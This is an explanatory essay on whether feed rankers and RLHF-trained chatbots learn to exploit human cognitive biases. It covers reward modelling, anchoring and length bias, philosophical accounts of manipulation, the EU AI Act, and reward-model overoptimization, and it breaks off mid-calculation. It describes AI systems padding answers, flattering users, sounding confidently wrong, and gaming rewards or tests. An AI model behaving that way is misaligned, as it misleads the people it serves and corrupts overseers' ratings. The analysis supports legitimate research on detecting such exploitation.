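# Whether learned models exploit human cognitive biases, and how such exploitation can be detected

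## Learned models, human responses and cognitive biases

A learned model is a computer system whose behavior comes from fitting it to data or rewards rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots are learned models, and so are the recommendation systems that choose which posts a person sees. Engineers fit many of these systems to human responses such as clicks, choices, ratings and approvals. Psychologists have spent half a century documenting cognitive biases, which are regular ways in which human judgment departs from some standard of good judgment. A system trained with rewards for clicks or good ratings could come to depend on these biases even if no engineer intended it.

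### How a model learns from human responses

A social media feed is the simpler case. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members, ranks posts by predicting what each member will do with them. The system gathers candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then estimates the probability that the member will linger on each post beyond a set time (a "long dwell"), like it, comment on it or share it. The system combines these probabilities into one score, using a weight for each action, and sorts the posts by score.

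The training data are records of posts that members saw, each labeled with what the member did next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predicted probabilities fit those labels. The newest version reads up to 1,000 of a member's recent posts interleaved with the member's actions, which let the engineers drop about 80 percent of the features the older model used. In live tests against the older model, time spent on the feed rose by 2.10 percent, and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52 percent. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the ranking code X announced in January 2026 also orders posts by predicted engagement rather than by hand-built features. Labels based on members' actions don't record the reasons for those actions, so a long dwell on a post can reflect interest or irritation.

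Chatbots learn from human responses less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides RLHF into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimizing the chatbot against that reward model. The process starts with a language model that already follows instructions reasonably well.

To collect preference data, a company shows people two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons suit this purpose because people are inconsistent when they assign numbers. Each record in the data contains the prompt, the two responses and a label showing which one the person chose.

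The reward model, usually a language model itself, takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. Its training typically relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to another:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The scores therefore reflect what raters chose, whether their reasons were good or bad.

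In the last part the chatbot produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot toward higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the quantity to maximize as

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

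where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their responses have diverged, and $\beta$ sets the price of divergence. The exact solution has a simple form: the ideal chatbot gives each response with its original probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, and raters prefer the first 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first response scores about 0.2 points higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal chatbot then gives it about seven times as often as the other ($e^{2} \approx 7.4$). Real training only approximates this solution, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the chatbot.

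According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), Christiano and colleagues pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, and Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2022 with InstructGPT. Some developers now skip the separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from the standpoint of statistics, names Direct Preference Optimization as the best-known way to do this. It fits the chatbot directly to the same human comparisons.

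### What a cognitive bias is

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) quotes an encyclopedia definition of cognitive bias as a "systematic error in judgment and decision-making common to all human beings". In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defines bias more carefully as a systematic discrepancy between the average judgment of a person or group and a true value or norm. The discrepancy is systematic because a bias pushes judgments the same way, whereas random slips cancel out over many judgments. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 200 biases have been catalogued and that no theory of their source is widely accepted.

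Anchoring is among the best-known cognitive biases. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune. Participants said whether the true figure was above or below the number on the wheel, then moved from that number to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the number 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. Their median estimate was 2,250 when the product was written as 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1 and 512 when it was written in ascending order.

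Another bias directly relevant to chatbots is a preference for the longer of two equally good answers. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of AI systems that grade speech, cites earlier research in attributing this bias to both people and AI judges. It is harder to establish than anchoring. In the human preference data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. This difference of less than 2 percent is not by itself evidence of bias, because the longer answers may have been better. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that people often favor explanations with more detail and support, which naturally run longer, and that users sometimes ask for longer answers.

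A cleaner test is to pad an answer with filler and have judges compare it with the original. A judge who assesses quality should rate the two equally or lean toward the original, while a judge who relies on length will prefer the padded version.

Knowing a human bias is not enough to predict what a given reward model will do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, varying whether the correct solution was concise or wordy. One model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7 percent of the time when it was wordy and 49.5 percent when it was concise, which is consistent with a preference for length. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. The one with the largest gap scored 81.2 percent when the correct solution was concise and 56.2 percent when it was wordy.

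### The dispute over the standard

The standard for calling anchoring a bias seems beyond argument, since a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, but calling a preference for length a bias requires someone to say what makes two answers "equally good". Lamparth and colleagues build this dependence on a standard into their mathematics. They call a feature such as length spurious only relative to a "true reward", and only if the expected true reward does not change with length once the response's other features are held fixed. Under a different true reward, length may not be spurious. Every claim of bias depends on a standard in this way, even the ones that look obvious, and psychologists have argued for decades over which standard to use.

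Tversky and Kahneman took their standard for judging responses from probability theory and statistics. In one experiment they gave people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. By Bayes' rule, which fixes how evidence should change a probability, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the engineer-heavy condition. The two sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. They were judging by how much the sketch resembled an engineer, which does not depend on how many engineers are in the group. Tversky and Kahneman called such shortcuts heuristics and wrote that they are "quite useful" in general but sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors". On this view, a response is flawed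 if it breaks a rule of logic or probability. This standard is precise for estimates but offers little basis for judging tastes. A person can violate Bayes' rule by believing that a padded answer is more likely to be correct, but not by simply liking it better.

Gigerenzer objects to the rules themselves, arguing that a statistical principle is not automatically a sensible norm for every situation. He also argues that many supposed errors shrink or vanish when the problem is presented in a form people can use. After a two-hour course in using "natural frequencies" (for example, 9 out of every 18 people who test positive have the disease) instead of conditional probabilities, students' correct Bayesian answers rose from 10 to 90 percent. He proposes judging a heuristic by how well it works in the environment where people use it, an approach he calls ecological rationality. In *The rationality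 wars* (2024), which he says he wrote as a contestant, not an observer, he bases rationality on "functionality in the world" rather than internal consistency.

Gigerenzer also questions whether biases harm people. He cites a review by Arkes and colleagues of over 100 studies of people with intransitive preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which found none showing that anyone could drain such a person of money through repeated trades. He concedes that this lack of evidence does not prove there is no harm. This matters for feeds and chatbots because the studies did not examine systems that adjust themselves to millions of people's responses.

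In terms of ecological rationality, whether it is a mistake to prefer longer answers depends on the setting. The preference is a good rule where longer answers are usually more thorough, but it fails once something breaks that link, as a chatbot that learns to pad its answers would. The flaw is then a mismatch between the rater's rule and the new setting, and the rule may have worked well before.

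A more recent position starts from the fact that thinking costs time and effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic as the one that maximizes the expected value of the resulting judgment minus the expected cost of reaching it:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \big)$$

Anchoring follows fairly naturally from this. A person starts from an initial number and adjusts it step by step. Each step improves the estimate but takes time, so the person stops when another step no longer seems worth the time, which leaves the estimate between the anchor and the truth. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in two experiments and found that people adjusted less when taking time was penalized more heavily and more when errors were, whether they generated the anchor themselves or the experimenter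 provided it. This is in tension with the 1974 finding that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring, although the tasks and incentives differed.

In one study of planning that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and their planning steps agreed with the optimal strategy about 55 percent of the time. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are in general. They also present their framework as a method for modeling the mind, not as a new standard for grading it, so it would be wrong to cite them as showing that biases are fine.

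Still, resource rationality changes what counts as a flawed response. If a rater has one minute to compare two chatbot answers and checking every claim would take ten, choosing the longer, more detailed-looking answer may be the best use of that minute. The method is reasonable even when it leads the rater to pick the worse answer, but a chatbot can gain from that choice as easily as from a foolish one.

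Psychologists still disagree about cognitive biases, but mostly over what to call the behavior. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty*, a theory paper from 2026, treats anchoring, base-rate neglect and many other biases as different weightings within a single Bayesian process rather than as separate failures of rationality. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* notes doubts about whether such behaviors should be called biases, but observes that they exist regardless. A model in training can make use of a predictable tendency in people's responses under any of these descriptions.

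Whether anyone should object does depend on the standard. A cognitive bias is best understood as a systematic departure of human judgment or choice from a *stated* standard. For feeds and chatbots, a natural candidate is the person's own considered judgment, meaning what they would conclude with time, the relevant information, and knowledge of how they are being influenced. Under this standard, a hurried rater who chooses a padded answer may have behaved sensibly, but the choice still counts as a departure if the rater would reverse it on a closer look.

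### Biased models, biased readers, and models that profit from bias

Writing on AI and cognitive bias tends to run together several situations that call for different evidence.

Sometimes the bias is the model's own and involves no human error. Developers often use language models in place of human raters, and these AI judges can be biased too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) ran the padding test on five of them. Three preferred padded answers, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred unpadded answers (−0.12) and still recognized the complete answer almost every time when the other had been cut short. In the AudioJudge study, when two spoken answers had been rated a tie, every model tested favored the longer one. Engineers have also built human-like biases into algorithms on purpose. Gulati and colleagues describe a spam filter that used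 two such biases and outperformed its competitors when training data were scarce.

Other work looks at biases in people who read a model's output. Kliegr and colleagues review twenty biases that could distort how people understand the rules a model has learned. Suppose a program finds that English-language films from 2006 get good ratings, with 80 percent accuracy and a tenth of the data behind it, and that films from 2006 by a certain director do so with 90 percent accuracy and a hundredth of the data. People tend to overweight the accuracy and underweight the amount of data, so they prefer the second rule even though it has less evidence behind it. The remedy is to present each rule as a count, such as "80 out of 100 films", instead of two percentages. The reader's error did not affect the program's training, which ended before anyone read the rule.

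Here, a model exploits a human bias if it depends on the bias because doing so raised its score in training. Businesses have long exploited biases deliberately, and Gulati and colleagues list casinos, addictive apps and advertising among the examples. A learned model can exploit a bias without anyone planning it. For example, if raters give padded answers higher scores, training can produce a chatbot that pads its answers.

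A model can exploit a bias it does not share. A shopping assistant could estimate prices flawlessly and still sell more by mentioning an expensive item first. Conversely, a language model that is itself prone to anchoring may gain nothing from anchoring in others. Having a bias and exploiting one are harder to tell apart when an AI judge supplies the ratings, because the chatbot may then learn to satisfy the judge's preference for long answers and not a person's. Lamparth and colleagues point out that estimates of how much a reward depends on a feature vary with who labeled the data, so a test on AI-labeled data cannot establish whether a model is exploiting people.

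## What it means for a model to exploit a bias

Suppose a company trains a video recommender to keep people watching. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes one way it could do this, which is to steer viewers into a long series. After several episodes, they keep watching because of the time they have already spent, not because they are interested. Psychologists call this the sunk cost fallacy.

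A learned model exploits a cognitive bias when it meets four conditions:

1. Its output depends on a feature. Changing that feature and nothing else would change what the model ranks, scores or writes.
2. The feature changes the human response by way of some mental process.
3. That process regularly leads people to respond differently from how they would on considered judgment.
4. The model came to depend on the feature because the resulting human responses raised its training objective.

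In the video example, the feature is that a video belongs to a long series, the response is another hour of watching, and the mental process is reluctance to abandon a series after spending time on it. Viewers would stop if they noticed this reluctance was keeping them there, and the recommender favors long series because they brought in more watch time during training. This can happen without anyone knowing what the mental process is, so a model could exploit a bias that psychologists have never described.

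### What goes wrong without each condition

Angry posts may do well on a social media feed without the ranking model depending on anger. The model might favor political posts, which happen to be angrier than most. Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that recommenders learned to promote anger and clickbait, which companies have had to demote, but they attribute at least part of the pattern to social networks and to supply and demand. If exploitation didn't require dependence, a correlation would be enough, even when hiding the anger from the model might hardly change the rankings.

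Exploiting a bias differs from gaming a flawed reward because the feature must act on a person's mind. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, describes a robot vacuum cleaner that was meant to stop bumping into things but learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. A chatbot can similarly game a reward model by finding phrases that the reward model scores highly but human raters dislike. Fresh human comparisons can correct this fault in the reward model. But if raters do prefer padded answers, the reward model has fitted its data correctly, and more comparisons of the same kind will only confirm the preference. Showing the chatbot's answers to new raters helps distinguish the two cases, because a feature that raises the reward model's score but not the raters' scores is not exploiting a human bias.

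Without the standard of considered judgment, helpful influence would count as exploitation. Carroll and colleagues mention software that learns which order of math exercises helps students most. This software is designed to change students' beliefs. Some researchers classify all intentional influence as manipulation, whether harmful or not, but almost any AI system that interacts with people influences them, so the label would barely distinguish between systems.

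Harm is another way to separate bad influence from good, but measuring it requires a baseline. People change anyway, often for the better, so how they were before they used a recommender is too crude a comparison. Carroll and colleagues discuss a comparison with how people would have changed without the recommender, which could mean with a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform at all. A definition based on considered judgment avoids that choice, but it doesn't settle which verdict counts when someone endorses, after a year with a feed, habits they would have rejected at the start. A partial answer is to ask people how much time they want to spend on the platform next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed.

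The condition about training excludes behavior that arises by chance. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model with random parameters could, with extremely low probability, behave like a master manipulator. The condition also excludes behavior that comes from instructions. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored 13 language models on 15 manipulation strategies over 13,000 conversations. Each scenario came with an instruction, visible only to the model under test, that set its main objective, and another language model played the user. A high score shows how a model behaves under a given objective, but not that human responses taught it to behave that way.

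The definition also excludes imitation, which is harder to accept. A language model that learned guilt trips from novels did so because copying them made it better at predicting text. Readers' guilt played no part in that learning, so the model isn't exploiting a bias, even though its guilt trips may work just as well as ones learned from people's reactions. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A developer can filter guilt trips out of the text, but if human ratings reward them, later training can bring them back.

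### Deception, persuasion and nudging

Deception is usually understood to involve intending someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. A bias can be exploited using only true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. It is also possible to lie to someone without exploiting a bias. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) imagine a person who gets their partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from the partner's mother, in which case the partner reasons correctly from a false premise.

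Language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that authoritative language may fool the people who rate them. If so, training has rewarded the model for falsehoods because its raters regularly mistake a confident tone for a sign of accuracy.

Susser and colleagues describe rational persuasion as offering reasons that people can think about and evaluate. A chatbot that wins approval this way doesn't exploit a bias, because its success doesn't depend on people departing from their considered judgment. An appeal to emotion isn't necessarily exploitative either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. The pictures may add no information, but a smoker could well want them to have an effect.

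A nudge is a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, such as putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Usually a person picks the nudge, so no model has learned anything. But when software tries thousands of page layouts and keeps the ones that sell most, a layout it keeps can meet all four conditions.

Any ranking unavoidably has some influence on the viewer, but that doesn't excuse every use of that influence. Some defenders of nudges argue that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and the same could be said of the top of a feed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man on a crowded subway car who uses the unavoidable bumping between passengers as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

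### What philosophers mean by manipulation

Exploitation overlaps most with manipulation, which philosophers have tried to define for decades without agreeing. Susser and colleagues define it as intentionally influencing someone's decisions by targeting their vulnerabilities, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. They list anchoring, framing and the urge to follow the crowd among the biases a manipulator can use, and they consider exploiting such biases the most alarming form of manipulation today. AI researchers still use this idea of hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user.

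The philosopher Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation does not have to be hidden. In one example, Zaire works in online marketing and understands how targeted advertising is done. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She tries to ignore them but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Klenk also has an argument that doesn't rest on such cases. If manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it, so whether he manipulates people depends on how alert they are. Klenk adds that this view encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues can reply that a failed attempt is still an attempt, but that doesn't help with Zaire, who understands the influence and changes her mind anyway. *Strengthening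 the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position, treating covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes backfires. Exploitation as defined here doesn't have to be hidden.

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) comes closer to the standard of considered judgment. Noggle argues that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A false belief falls short, as does fear out of proportion to the danger. In a 2025 revision, Noggle extends the account to pressure such as nagging, which works by getting people to act against their better judgment.

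The 1996 version defines manipulation by the manipulator's own ideals, so Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centered. This definition is hard to apply to learned models. A feed-ranking model has no view about what its users ought to believe, so it can't try to make them fall short of that view. A standard based on considered judgment instead uses the judgment of the person being influenced.

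Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used reveals any reasons the person might have for it. Klenk later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "carelessness" suggested laziness rather than scheming.

This fits a recommender well, because click counts don't measure whether a post gave anyone a good reason to click. But it would be too broad as an account of exploitation. A model trained on clicks is just as indifferent when it puts the most useful post first, and Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children in this sense, probably permissibly.

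### Whether exploitation requires intent

Manipulation ordinarily suggests intent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several positions on algorithms that seem to manipulate without it. One is that manipulation needs no intent, and another is that it needs intent that algorithms lack. Others are that algorithms manipulate only in a looser sense, or that a designer's failure to take care is enough. Conscious intent may be unnecessary even when people manipulate each other. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who give her too little attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to.

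Carroll and colleagues propose a thin notion of intent, in which a system intends a behavior if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. Without a requirement of intent, they warn, a definition of manipulation might cover a recommender that tries actions at random in order to learn and once does something covert, harmful and profitable, which seems too lax. They also report that there is no agreed way to measure intent. One proposal, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, requires that the system had alternatives and that its action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own model of the world. This test is hard to apply to language models, which don't come with a world model that investigators can simply read.

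Under the condition about training, the recommender's random action isn't exploitation when it first occurs. If the action succeeds and training makes it more frequent, the model has come to depend on it. Investigators can look for this by comparing versions of a model from before and after training on human responses, without having to decide whether the model planned anything.

Schneier's comparison with Volkswagen shows why a definition of exploitation should not require intent. Volkswagen's engineers programmed engines to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them, which they could not have done without knowing they were cheating. An AI system given the goal of maximizing performance while passing the tests might find the same trick without understanding that it was cheating. That would not excuse its makers, and Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for the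 safety of their systems even when those systems act unpredictably.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a study app shows learners their streak, the number of days in a row they have practiced, and has learned when to show it by maximizing daily visits. The streak brings people back because they hate to lose what they have built up. Someone who wanted a push to practice every day may be glad of it. Late one night, the same person rushes through the easiest lesson to keep the streak and learns nothing. If on reflection they would rather have slept, the app exploited them that night, though perhaps not on other days. Training the app on later test results instead of visits would remove most of the reward for such sessions and keep the reward for useful ones.

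Manipulation can cause some unease even when it helps people do what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of a man who manipulates a woman into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. His action seems right on balance, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation.

Clear formatting is also difficult to classify, because the same reader may prefer it for two reasons. Headings and short lists may make an answer easier to follow and check, which is a reason the reader would endorse, but the reader may also take neatness as a sign of accuracy. A chatbot that learns to format its answers may therefore be exploiting a bias only in part. An experimenter could estimate how much by formatting wrong answers as neatly as right ones. The formatting should reduce votes for the wrong answers if it helps raters catch errors,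 and increase them if it merely impresses raters.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to praise a poem, and it does. Yue and colleagues count sycophancy among their manipulation strategies, but this user understands what the chatbot is doing and wants it. The user can enjoy the praise without departing from considered judgment, but believing it and paying to print 500 copies may well be a departure. Anyone claiming exploitation therefore has to specify which response they mean and what caused the praise. A chatbot that praises poems only on request is following an instruction, while one that praises every poem because praise has raised its ratings meets the condition about training.

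The Müller-Lyer illusion makes two equal lines look unequal by adding arrowheads to their ends, and they still look unequal after one measures them. An image generator trained on sales could learn to use a similar effect to make packages look bigger. A shopper who knows the trick would still see a big package and might still buy it, but the purchase wouldn't show that they endorse the influence, because their considered judgment is that the package is small. If shoppers correct for the illusion and buy what they would have bought from a plain photograph, the illusion hasn't affected sales, even though they still see it.

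### The European Union's legal test

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain AI practices outright, including harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025 and are not binding, divide Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
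- The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behavior, and from that behavior to the harm. Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. A bias that nearly everyone shares, such as anchoring, fits more naturally under Article 5(1)(a).

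The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, but left points (a) and (b) unchanged. The amendment added prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material.

The law doesn't require a human to intend the manipulation, even though it uses the word "purposefully". The European Commission reads the phrase as covering techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choices or "objectively aim" to do so, and says they typically exploit cognitive biases. It expressly includes systems that learn manipulation because their training data contain it, citing Carroll and colleagues, or because manipulative techniques can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. This makes the law broader than the definition of exploitation, which excludes imitation. The law also covers people who know about an influence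 but can't resist it, such as Zaire.

Incidental manipulation does not count as a purposeful technique, provided the company has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had earlier used intent to make a similar distinction between chance behavior and a systematic pattern.

A shopping assistant trained on sales might mention an expensive loan first so that the next one seems cheap. A regulator could establish the distortion by having the assistant present the same loans in different orders to randomly chosen groups of customers. If more people borrow when the expensive loan comes first, the order has changed decisions. The regulator must also show that the order impaired customers' ability to make an informed decision. Evidence that many borrowers would reverse their decision on reflection would help show this, though the law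 doesn't require it. The regulator also doesn't have to prove how the assistant was trained, but could use its training history to rebut a claim that the behavior was incidental.

Harm is probably the hardest element to prove for everyday exploitation. Recital 29 of the Act, which guides its interpretation, refers to sufficiently important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. Unaffordable debt could qualify, but a vote for a padded answer could not, and an evening lost to a video series almost certainly wouldn't. Under the recital, common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The European Commission also wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

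Outsiders would struggle to assemble this evidence. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023 that most popular recommenders are proprietary, and that Twitter had published parts of its algorithm but not the weights, the learned numbers that determine its rankings. Companies also have little reason to publicize proof that their systems manipulate people.

Since the 2026 amendment, EU bodies have been mainly responsible for enforcement against the largest systems. With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office supervises chatbots whose makers also developed the underlying model, and the European Commission can supervise AI built into very large platforms and search engines. An investigation of those platforms would start with the risk assessments and audits already required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

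## The argument that training on human responses produces exploitation

The argument that ordinary training leads to exploitation has four premises:

1. The training objective is a human response, or a prediction of one.
2. Human responses reflect people's biases as well as what they value.
3. Some outputs the model could produce would raise the response by acting on a bias.
4. Training searches well enough to find those outputs and make them more common.

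If all four are true, training produces exploitation as defined above.

### The objective is a human response

Feeds train on clicks and chatbots train on ratings, so this premise describes common practice. The result can change when the premise fails. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) considers managers who are biased against African American applicants, and an algorithm trained to predict how well the people they hired perform. The algorithm would hire more African American applicants than it would if the managers had been fair, because applicants who got past biased managers tended to be unusually strong. The managers' bias affected who entered the data, but the algorithm learned to predict job performance, not the managers' opinions. Amazon instead trained a hiring algorithm on its own past hiring decisions. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) reports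 that this algorithm revealed a gender bias in those decisions that had escaped notice.

Developers can avoid training on human responses where a computer can check the result, for instance by running tests on code. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that if such a checker rewards the wrong thing, the fault lies in how someone specified it. The objection succeeds for those tasks, but no checker can settle whether advice is wise or a post is worth reading. An AI judge that learned from human preferences may have learned the biases in them too.

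A company could ask people what they want instead of watching what they do. Morewedge and colleagues favor using these answers with behavioral data but not relying on them alone, because people often can't explain their own preferences. Survey answers are also human responses, so a model trained on them could learn to flatter the people who give them.

### Responses mix value with bias

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart" pantry that restocks itself based on what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so buys only small bags. Because the Doritos always get eaten, the pantry orders bigger and bigger bags. It has learned what the owner will eat, which isn't the same as what the owner wants to eat.

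Real examples are less tidy but support the same conclusion. Morewedge and colleagues say that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. Kleinberg et al. describe an audit of Facebook, which found that the main feed ranked posts by friends of another ethnicity or religion below posts by friends of the user's own, although users said they valued the two about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions didn't show this pattern. Kleinberg et al. attribute the difference to people choosing friends more deliberately than posts. The two systems differ in other ways, but time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory experiment, which supports this explanation.

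Collecting millions of responses averages out random errors but not the biases that raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions could also bias raters' judgments in the same direction, though they have not tested this.

A harder objection is that outsiders may mistake a preference for a bias. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, stress that people make mistakes and also differ in what they want, so a choice that looks like a mistake may suit the person who made it. But the premise is only that some responses depart from considered judgment, which can be true even if no one knows which responses do. The objection is a bigger problem for detecting exploitation, since choices alone may fit several accounts of what a person values.

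### Some outputs raise the response through bias

A model can exploit a bias only if the bias affects some outputs more than others. If a cheerful rater adds a point to every answer, the ranking stays the same. Even when a bias favors some outputs, differences in quality may outweigh it. A rater who enjoys agreement may still prefer a correct answer to a flattering one.

These points limit the premise but don't refute it, because exploitation only requires that the bias outweigh other considerations for some outputs. Length, praise and a confident tone vary from answer to answer, and adding a paragraph is usually easier than fixing an error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that reducing complex preferences to a single score favors easily measured traits such as verbosity and deferential formatting.

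Appealing to a bias can also use up a resource that quality depends on, such as the viewer's time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a general version of this. If a system maximizes an objective that omits some of the things people care about, and it settles on a final state, the omitted things are at their lowest possible level in that state. The proof assumes that the included and omitted things compete for limited resources, which is plausible for a viewer's time but less so for an answer's formatting.

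### Training finds those outputs

Even if training rewards a model for exploiting a bias, the model may never learn how to do it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also includes a penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting model, which might rule out strange new tactics.

Exploitation doesn't require an unusual tactic. If the starting model sometimes pads its answers, training can make it do so more often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimizing against an imperfect reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgments, and then optimized a chatbot against the smaller ones. The large model's score for the chatbot rose at first and later fell. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping early, and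 did not measurably improve that score at a given distance from the starting model. This experiment concerns flaws in the smaller reward models, not in people, but it shows that ordinary training can find and magnify flaws without anyone pointing them out.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A chatbot can then earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely departing from its starting model and without becoming more useful. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so the result describes a possible failure rather than one shown in current chatbots. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that feedback between recommenders and their users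 might cause heavy tails.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

A small calculation shows how much selecting for high ratings favors quality and how much it favors bias. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers and returns the one with the highest rating. Each rating $R$ is the sum of the answer's quality $Q$, which is how good it is on considered judgment, and a bias effect $B$. $Q$ and $B$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. $Q$ has a standard deviation of 1, and $B$ has a standard deviation of $s$.

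Because the two parts are independent, their variances add, and the rating has variance $1+s^2$. The covariance between quality and rating is 1, which is just the variance of quality. For normal variables, the expected quality of an answer rated $r$ is $r$ times the covariance divided by the variance of the rating. The same reasoning gives the bias effect:

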